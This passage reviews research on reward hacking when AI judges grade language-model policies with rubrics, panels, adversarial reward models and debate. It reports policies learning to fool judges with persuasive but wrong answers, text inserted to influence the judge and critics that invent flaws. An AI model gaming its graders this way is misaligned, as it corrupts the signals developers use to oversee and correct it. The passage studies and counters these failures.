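These comparisons don't prove that the trained answers are worse, because the judges without a rubric had a written standard too. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate, and padding lowers scores for conciseness and relevance, two of the qualities they rated. The same policy had improved on HealthBench's doctor-written criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the two-way comparison on HealthBench questions, the opposite verdicts dropped to a third of cases, and the overall rating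 fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to absence criteria, which may explain part of the difference. No doctor compared the whole answers, so the estimate of the loss is only as reliable as the three AI models that judged them. But the judges' instructions alone can't easily explain a fall of almost three points in conciseness.

Adding criteria against bad behaviour is the obvious fix, and He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it when they used rubrics to train instruction following in *AdvancedIF*. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the policies trained in that work had begun producing odd artefacts and long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. He, Li and colleagues responded with a fixed set of negative criteria, which can stop only the tricks that someone has already noticed.

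### Rubrics that make a judge worse

A rubric with poorly chosen criteria can make a judge less accurate, even if the judge would have recognised the better answer without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better with rubrics on nine of Xu and colleagues' ten tests, but on the tenth, a set of ordinary chat questions, its score fell from 89.6 to 79.6.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways a rubric can let a wrong answer pass. It can omit a necessary check. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. A criterion can also be too vague. If it requires a definition of convergence without saying what the definition is, a wrong definition passes. In their tests, GPT-4.1 mini judged pairs of answers using rubrics that a model had written directly from the question. On reasoning questions,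 it chose the right answer 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

More elaborate rubric writing doesn't reliably help. Recursive rubric decomposition, a 2026 method that keeps refining its criteria, raised average accuracy over the nine test sets from 70.1% to 72.1%. But it lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.9% to 80.9% and also did worse on both sets of chat questions. Ding and colleagues found that rubric edits that pass a validation check can still shift a judge's preferences on other data.

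### Dropping criteria at random

Some repairs leave the rubric alone and change how training uses it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, noticed that many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of prompts. A policy that finds a cheap way to satisfy one of them, perhaps by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, earns the reward at every step. Their method works as follows:

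- At each training step, a program removes a random share of the prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three.
- The judge's verdicts on the remaining criteria produce the reward, with the same criteria for all 16 answers in the group, so that the answers stay comparable.
- The next time the prompt comes up, the program draws a new selection.

This needs no extra calls to the judge. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to other questions. Without dropout, the reference judge's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the reference judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400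 and 600.

| Policy and field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed a policy's peak score, so the benefit comes from a slower decline after the peak. In science, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer could get most of this benefit by stopping training at the peak, but would need a reference judge to find the peak.

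The evidence is weaker for medicine than for science. Nearly every result comes from a single run. The researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, and it scored 26.2 and then 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. That 3.1-point difference is larger than any gain from dropout in medicine. The five- to seven-point gains in science are harder to attribute to variation between runs.

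Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried *block dropout*, which removes similar criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so a shortcut that satisfies the requirement usually still gets some credit. Removing them as a block drops the requirement half the time. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings, but the 2.8 depends on which of the repeated medical runs one compares, and in the earlier pair ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

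The researchers offer a partial explanation. Suppose two answers each lead their group by one point, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth a quarter of a point each. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average half a point, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second 0.25. The update for the answer that relies on a single criterion is therefore noisier, which should slow the policy's learning of shortcuts that exploit a single criterion. They call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. Noise tends to average out over many updates, so dropout would probably delay exploitation more than prevent it. In runs of two full passes over the data, the policy with dropout kept its lead.

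Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most instead lowered the medical policy's score to 27.0, from 28.2 without any intervention. The researchers suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

Dropout does not change how a judge interprets the criteria. Under the original hospital rubric, the naming judge marks the bare list as meeting all six criteria, so the list scores 1.00 whichever of them the program removes. When the program removes the length criterion, the full explanation also scores 1.00 and ties with the list, but it never wins. Dropout can weaken a shortcut that depends on a few criteria, but not a misreading that affects them all.

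### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose, tries to find the misreading first. It starts from a rubric that a model has written directly from the request and repeats a cycle of attack and repair:

1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion but fail the task.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
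3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect, keeping the other valid criteria.
4. The judge regrades the answer, which must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer model checks the revision before the next round.

The cycle ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change. In tests, it raised the judge's accuracy on the nine sets of answer pairs from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from sharper wording.

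The model that writes the rubric can matter more than the repairs. On that benchmark, JudgeBench, the judge's accuracy with rubrics by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 62.1% before repair and 73.6% after. With rubrics by GLM-5.1, a more capable model, it was 85.4% before repair and 86.3% after. JudgeBench consists of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions, and a model that can solve a question can probably put the right answer into the criteria. The judge then only has to check responses against that answer, so its judgment depends on the answer being correct.

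Policies trained on repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. The gains held after adjusting for length and formatting, which suggests the policies weren't just writing longer answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking because they didn't measure exploitation during training.

In the hospital case, an attacker might well write the bare list, and the naming judge would give it full marks. The rubric then changes only if the quality judge rates naming a risk without explaining it as a serious defect. If the quality judge also reads "mention" as "name", the attack fails and the rubric doesn't change. RubricArmor moves the interpretation from the judge, which grades every answer in training, to the quality judge, which decides once per defect. This is an improvement, because a developer can afford a stronger model or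 a person for a few decisions per prompt. In the experiments, though, a single model played the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so they probably shared the same blind spots. The researchers acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Xu and colleagues use human or AI preferences to determine the criteria. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has two models, both starting from Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other, the judge, uses it to choose between two answers, one of which is already labelled as preferred. After a warm-up on existing examples, training alternates between the two models. First the rubric writer is frozen, and the judge earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer and a smaller one for going through the criteria in the required format. Then the judge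 is frozen, and the writer earns a reward whenever its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.

The trained pair scored 74.8 on average over the ten tests of judging. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics scored 58.9, and an earlier system that had learned both tasks only by imitation scored 70.1. Training the writer before the judge lowered the score to 72.4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the writer learning only from whether the judge succeeds, which means an unreliable judge gives it a noisy signal. A policy trained with this pair outperformed the one trained on checklists on three of the four tests in the table above, and kept improving over three rounds of DPO.

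The shared reward doesn't depend on whether the rubric means what it appears to mean. Suppose the labelled answers are usually the longer ones. The writer could learn to write "the response is thorough", and the judge could learn to treat "thorough" as "long". They would recover the labels, and an auditor reading the rubric would find nothing wrong with it. This is the co-adaptation described earlier, here between the rubric's writer and the judge. The labels keep the pair's choices from drifting far on the kinds of answers they cover. But the labels record only which answer is better, not why, so the reasons in the rubric are only as trustworthy as the two models' use of words in their normal senses. Xu and colleagues don't test for this. Giving the trained rubrics to a judge that had no part in the training would show whether other readers understand them the same way.

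### Rewriting rubrics as the policy changes

The last fix is to keep updating the rubric, because a policy develops habits that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, as the medical policy did with its long lists of claims. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) has a model compare pairs of answers during training and turn the differences into new criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train models that write research reports.

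In the scores that Xu and colleagues collected, the online method raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 55.0%, compared with 36.2% for the policy trained on checklists. After adjustment for length, however, the online method lowered the model's win rate from 36.2% to 30.4%. Much of the apparent gain must have come from longer answers, although the figures come from different papers and may not be strictly comparable. Rewriting the criteria did not stop the policy from growing more verbose, and may have encouraged it. If the comparing model tends to rate longer answers as more complete, it will write criteria that ask for completeness.

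Online rewriting shares the strengths and weaknesses of refitting a judge on the policy's latest answers. It can catch a new habit if whoever compares the answers sees it as a fault. It also changes the standard during training, so a rise in the training score may reflect better answers or easier criteria. Rescoring old answers separates the two, provided that one fixed judge applies every version of the rubrics. If the bare list scores 0.51 under the first version and 0.79 under the tenth, the rewriting has changed what "mention" means.

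## Panels, independent judges and adversarial judges

Rubrics limit what a judge has to interpret, but one judge still decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a policy can score well by exploiting that judge's mistakes. Developers can add more judges, make a judge work out its own view before it reads the answer, or train another model to expose the judge's errors. Each remedy depends on at least one model in the system not making the same mistake.

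### When errors cancel

In the earlier selection example, a judge picked the best of 16 answers whose quality and bias both had a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's expected quality was 1.25. Suppose *J* judges score the answers instead and the developer averages their scores. If each judge's bias has variance σ² and any two judges' biases have correlation ρ, the variance of the average bias is

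$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five judges with unrelated biases cuts the variance from 1 to 0.2, which raises the winner's expected quality to 1.61, out of a possible 1.77. If the judges' biases have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 and the winner's expected quality rises to 1.40. Using 100 such judges would raise it only to 1.44, because averaging reduces only the errors that judges don't share.

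The average of *J* judges with correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges, a figure called the *effective number* of judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and no panel with that correlation can be equivalent to more than 2.

The rule for combining scores also matters. Suppose three judges grade the hospital summary from earlier, and some read "mention" as "name" while others read it as "explain". The table shows what the bare list would score. Every panel gives the partial explanation 0.70 and the full explanation 0.88.

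| Panel | Average score | Majority vote on each criterion | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One naming judge, two explaining judges | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two naming judges, one explaining judge | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Three naming judges | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Taking the lowest score lets a single judge that expects an explanation block the bare list, but it also lets a single bad judge block a good answer. For example, a judge that read "mention" as "quote the report's own words" would give the full explanation a low score, and that score would stand whatever the other two judges gave.

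### Ensembles of reward models

The first panels researchers tested were groups of reward models, which they called ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It used a larger "gold" model to stand in for real quality. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the lowest score and the penalised average showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised average reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

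*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because every member made some of the same errors. Wolf and colleagues saw no clear gain from combining the judges from successive rounds of retraining.

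Those ensembles had a weakness because their members learned from the same preference data. General language models from competing developers might make more varied mistakes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) of Apple had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, judge whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

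The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, which is higher than the judges' average of 67.5% but about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer can't always tell in advance which judge is best, so a panel still offers some protection against picking a poor one. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

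Better judges may be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was already known. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. It found more correlation among models from the same developer too, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much between models from different developers as between models from the same one.

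Some of the 0.56 could come from mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges each make unrelated mistakes on 4% of pairs. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues flipped labels at random and saw little change, but they report this for the panel of small models, which were wrong more than a third of the time, so label mistakes would account for a smaller share of their apparent errors.

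The three strong models also tended to disagree with people on the same items in a safety dataset. They matched human choices only 71% of the time, and their disagreements had a correlation of 0.60. When one of them rejected the human choice, another did so roughly 70% of the time. They may share a misreading of "harmless", or a defensible reading that the annotators didn't hold. The same doubt applies to the three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used to check their training judge.

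Adding the five small models to six stronger ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on the first dataset. The majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the strong trio alone. A varied panel can therefore be less accurate on ordinary answers. It might still be harder for a policy to exploit, but Hossain and colleagues' comparisons use fixed answers, so they don't test this.

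Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at grading with written criteria. Their errors were correlated, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when told to watch for the scope of a criterion and for words like "not". The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading by every judge and conventions that the criteria never state, but its data can't separate them. Either of these two would mean the judges misread the text in the same way.

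### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can identify an error they all make. For example, if three judges all give the bare list 1.00, the list may deserve that score, or it may deserve 0.30 and each judge has overrated it by 0.70. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between judges, and averaging already reduces those. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence of quality.

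They also measured how much a panel of five judges helped. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the judges chose one answer per problem. Averaging the five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 points more than single judges did on average, though more than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of five other rules for combining or choosing judges clearly beat the plain average. The panel overrated the winning answer less than single judges did, so its training score would have been more accurate even where its choice was hardly better.

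### A model that learned to convince its judges

These comparisons leave out the policy's role in the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a policy on its own verdicts, then used panels to grade what it had learned to write.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and then judged them without seeing the correct results. DPO trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. Zhou held back the correct answers as a hidden check. Across three repetitions, tested on 1,319 new problems, the judge passed an average of 94% of answers, up from 72% before training. The share of answers that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

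A control run with the same algorithm rewarded agreement with the true answer instead. The judge's pass rate then rose with accuracy, which improved by about three points, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. The convincing wrong answers were tidily laid out but had faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so length was not what fooled the judge.

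Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate, and *m* the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge passes most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

$$p=a(1-m)+(1-a)f$$

Subtracting *a* gives the gap between the judge's verdict and the truth:

$$p-a=(1-a)f-a\,m$$

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *f* was 0.651 and *m* was 0.036. The gap between the pass rate (0.716) and the accuracy was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. In one of the three repetitions, training raised *f* to 0.906 and barely changed *a* and *m*, which widened the gap to 0.72. The gap after training averaged 0.74 across all three.

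Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. The table compares this ceiling with the gaps Zhou observed. In the rows marked "short answers", the policy had to reply in a fixed format with little room for reasoning.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
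| 8 billion, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4 billion, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4 billion, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

The ceiling follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so no experiment could break it as long as accuracy holds steady, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. The experiments show how close training gets to it. The ceiling also explains why a small gap is weak evidence of a sound judge. With full reasoning, the gap was under nine points even though the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, because there were few wrong answers to accept.

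When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, training raised the pass rate by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not raise it in the other two.

### Other judges fell for the same answers

Zhou gave the Qwen policy's answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after the policy trained on its own verdicts.

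| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The figures come from the panel's best repetition, and even then it did only slightly better than Llama, its strictest member. Across all three repetitions, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

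If the three judges' errors had been independent, a panel with these individual rates would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or 47%, of the wrong answers. The overlap between their errors accounts for the other eight points of the 55%. Before training, the same calculation gives 24%, against an observed 44%. Most of the panel's later failure therefore occurs because training made each judge worse individually, even though only one of them took part.

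Training against the panel made the problem worse. The panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 73% at the end, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from 56% to 85%. On the same 128 test problems, a policy trained against Llama alone ended with a gap of 0.40, compared with about 0.61 for the policy that judged itself, so one strict judge from another family helped somewhat.

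A similar transfer occurred outside mathematics, where Liu and colleagues found that answers written to please one judge also fooled GPT-4.1.

### The theorem about panels

Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key all score the same signal *s*, which is how plausible an answer looks. The theorem assumes that every judge is at least as likely to accept a wrong answer when *s* is higher, and that the judges' errors are independent once *s* is fixed. Under these assumptions, a panel that requires unanimity accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges would.

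For example, suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and a panel accepts an answer only when all three of its judges do. Each judge accepts 90% of the plausible wrong answers and 10% of the rest, or half of all wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Because the judges tend to be fooled by the same answers, it accepts 73% of the plausible ones and almost none of the rest, or 36.5% overall. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 73% of them, even though the judges haven't changed.

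Zhou proves that raising *s* can't lower a panel's acceptance rate under any rule where an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes and averages with a threshold are both rules of this kind. Panels still help, because a panel that requires unanimity to accept never accepts more than its strictest member.

The assumption that all judges respond to *s* in the same direction is reasonable for arithmetic, where a tidy solution looks right to any judge that doesn't redo the sum. It is less reasonable for principles, because the naming judge and the explaining judge respond to a bare list in opposite ways, and the earlier studies of disagreement found many such splits. A panel with both readings can stop a policy from exploiting either one alone. The theorem applies again where the two readings agree, for example if both judges credit a confident explanation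 of a risk that isn't in the report.

### A judge that answers first

Changing the order of the judge's work solved the problem, which adding judges had not done. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write "My answer:" followed by its own result before any comparison, with the policy's answer still in view, and accepted an answer only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. The test used 128 problems, of which roughly 90 had wrong answers, so the number of wrong answers accepted fell from about 64 to one.

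A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on these problems. A false-positive rate of 71.9% is so far above that limit that the judge's supposed recalculation must have been following the answer it was shown. Zhou measures this dependence by how far the false-positive rate exceeds the judge's own error rate.

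A Llama judge improved in the same way, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers once it had to give its own answer first. When the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers at all, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set. Zhou also used that version as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training, which stopped the deception, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

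A judge that works out its own solution before scoring must be able to do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick from 16 programs and compared their approval of the chosen program with the results of hidden tests. An 8-billion-parameter judge overrated its choices by 38 points when it scored them directly and by 23 when it wrote its own solution first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first raised the figure from 59 to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong.

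### How far this carries to principles

Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low by forcing it to answer with little reasoning, so the 0.74 gap doesn't estimate what happens in normal training. The identity still applies if *a* becomes the share of criteria that an answer actually meets. Policies trained on rubrics often miss many criteria, which leaves room for a large gap. In one medical run of the rubric dropout study, the training judge's score reached 72% while the reference judge's was around 28%, a gap of 44 points out of a possible 72. The reference judge can also be wrong, and if it shares the training judge's errors, the real gap is larger.

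Having the judge answer first works less well for principles, because a principle has no single correct result to write down. Two good summaries of the hospital report can have almost no sentences in common. The nearest equivalent is for the judge to write down what the principle requires before it sees the answer, and Zhou suggests such committed rubrics as future work. A judge could read the report, list the four risks, and note what a manager would have to know about each, so that a persuasive summary could not loosen its standard.

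Rubric training already does much of this, with mixed results. In the Scale AI runs, GPT-4o-mini graded against fixed criteria, yet by the end of training most of its new credits were wrong. It still had to decide whether a sentence met each criterion, and that is a judgment of plausibility. In mathematics, once the judge has committed to an answer, a program can compare it with the answer in the response, so the response has no chance to persuade the judge.

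Writing the criteria first also preserves any misreading. The naming judge would commit to "names all four risks" and pass every bare list. RubricArmor, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, compared five prompted methods of writing rubrics. Criteria that a model wrote straight from the request were the least accurate of the five, and three small models trained to write rubrics did worse still, with average accuracies of 64 to 68%. RubricArmor's cycle of attack and repair did best. It also ends before the policy writes anything, so criteria can be improved with examples of failure without the policy influencing them.

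A developer could test whether answers change how a judge reads a principle by having the judge state its reading before and after it sees an answer, then counting how often the two readings lead to different verdicts. A high count would show that answers are changing the judge's standard, and comparing counts across principles would show which are most affected.

### Training a judge on the answers that fool it

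Adversarial methods go looking for the judge's errors before the policy does. Researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a method for reward models that works as follows:

1. They take the reward model they want to test and a second one, and train an attacking policy. If the target's score for an answer is above that of an ordinary answer, the attacker earns the target's score minus 8 to 12 times the second model's score.
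2. They keep the attacks on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
3. They add about 1,000 pairs to the target's training data, each with an ordinary answer as the better one and an attack as the worse one, and train the target again from scratch.
4. They repeat the process, and after two rounds the attacks no longer succeed.

Suppose the naming judge is the target, the explaining judge is the second model and the multiplier is 10. The attacker's reward is 1.00 − 3.0 = −2.0 for the bare list and 0.88 − 8.8, or about −7.9, for the full explanation. The attacker therefore learns to write bare lists, and the naming judge learns to give them lower scores.

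The attacks worked on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human reviewers agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79 to 100% of sampled pairs, compared with 18 to 24% for answers from an ordinary policy trained too long. Each model overrated a different kind of text that any reader would reject, and attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so the gain was mostly in stability. The whole process took three times as much computing as normal training, and adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. A method that uses answers to unrelated prompts as the bad examples came fairly close to these results with much less computing.

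These results seem to contradict Zhou's, whose policy found errors that transferred between judges. Much of the difference comes from how the attacker searches. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker is rewarded most for answers on which two models disagree, so it finds weaknesses that only one of them has. As they acknowledge, it can't find answers that both models overrate, so it misses the shared errors that make panels fail.

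The method carries a further risk with principles because it treats a low score from the second model as a sign of a bad answer. If the explaining judge were the target and the naming judge the second model, the attacker might write a summary that describes each danger clearly but never uses the report's name for it. Retraining would teach the explaining judge to give that summary a lower score, which would move it toward the naming judge's reading. Human reviewers would catch this if they checked the attacks, but the method saves money by not asking them to label its training pairs.

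### Training a critic against the policy

A critic, unlike another vote, gives the judge a reason to look at a particular flaw. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides before a judge who may know less than either. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in full-scale training at Google DeepMind.

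A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as both solver and critic on hard mathematics problems, writing a solution and then arguing against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge, and its weights stayed fixed. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

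Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text meant to influence the judge, and the judge's written evaluations had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

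The critic had to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Without a critic, showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than showing it one.

Rewards also overrode the critic's written instructions. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and another told it to make the strongest case against the solver. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguities in the wording of the problem and rarely conceded.

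### When debate fails

In early runs, the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, this kind of training produces a critic that exploits the judge. They prevented this by penalising critiques over a set limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

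A weaker judge is easier to mislead. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and held its replies to under 50 words, the critic began inventing flaws and misquoting the solution. Letting the solver reply once more restored much of the lost accuracy, although the solver used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in that reply. With the stronger judge, the extra round made no difference.

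Kenton and colleagues describe other results from 2026 that are less favourable. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues attribute their better result partly to harder problems, which left both roles room to improve.

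They also warn that debate may work less well where no fact settles the matter, as with the hospital summary. A critic could tell the naming judge that a bare list leaves the reader unable to act, and the judge might accept this as a reason to read "mention" differently. But the critic earns the same reward for any objection that works, so it could also object that the full explanation is too long for a busy reader, or that it explains one risk less fully than the others. In the mathematics runs, quibbles about wording seldom won a majority of the votes, because the problem still had one right answer. A dispute about what a word requires may consist entirely of such quibbles, and a policy under that pressure might learn to write summaries that are hard to object to, whether or not a busy reader would want them.

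## What developers report from their own models

Researchers trained most of the policies described so far to study reward hacking, usually with a single judge. A company that trains a model for release combines many rewards in one run and may learn of a misreading only when somebody notices an odd habit. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described such habits in their own models.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

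In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming, but with GPT-5.4 a few months later the words became common enough to prompt a second investigation.

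Most of the goblin mentions came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its written instructions included a requirement that the model "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that setting, since (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

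The instructions might explain some of this, but the habit had grown from model to model, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

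That figure counts datasets, not answers, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of the advantage. If its training normalises scores as GRPO does, a small advantage could have been enough. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more whimsical in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the whimsy. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again would help show which one the reward favoured, but OpenAI doesn't mention such a test.

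OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but over training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the instructions, they might have risen from 0.2 to 0.6 per thousand without them. OpenAI infers that the style transferred from the Nerdy training to answers given without the instructions.

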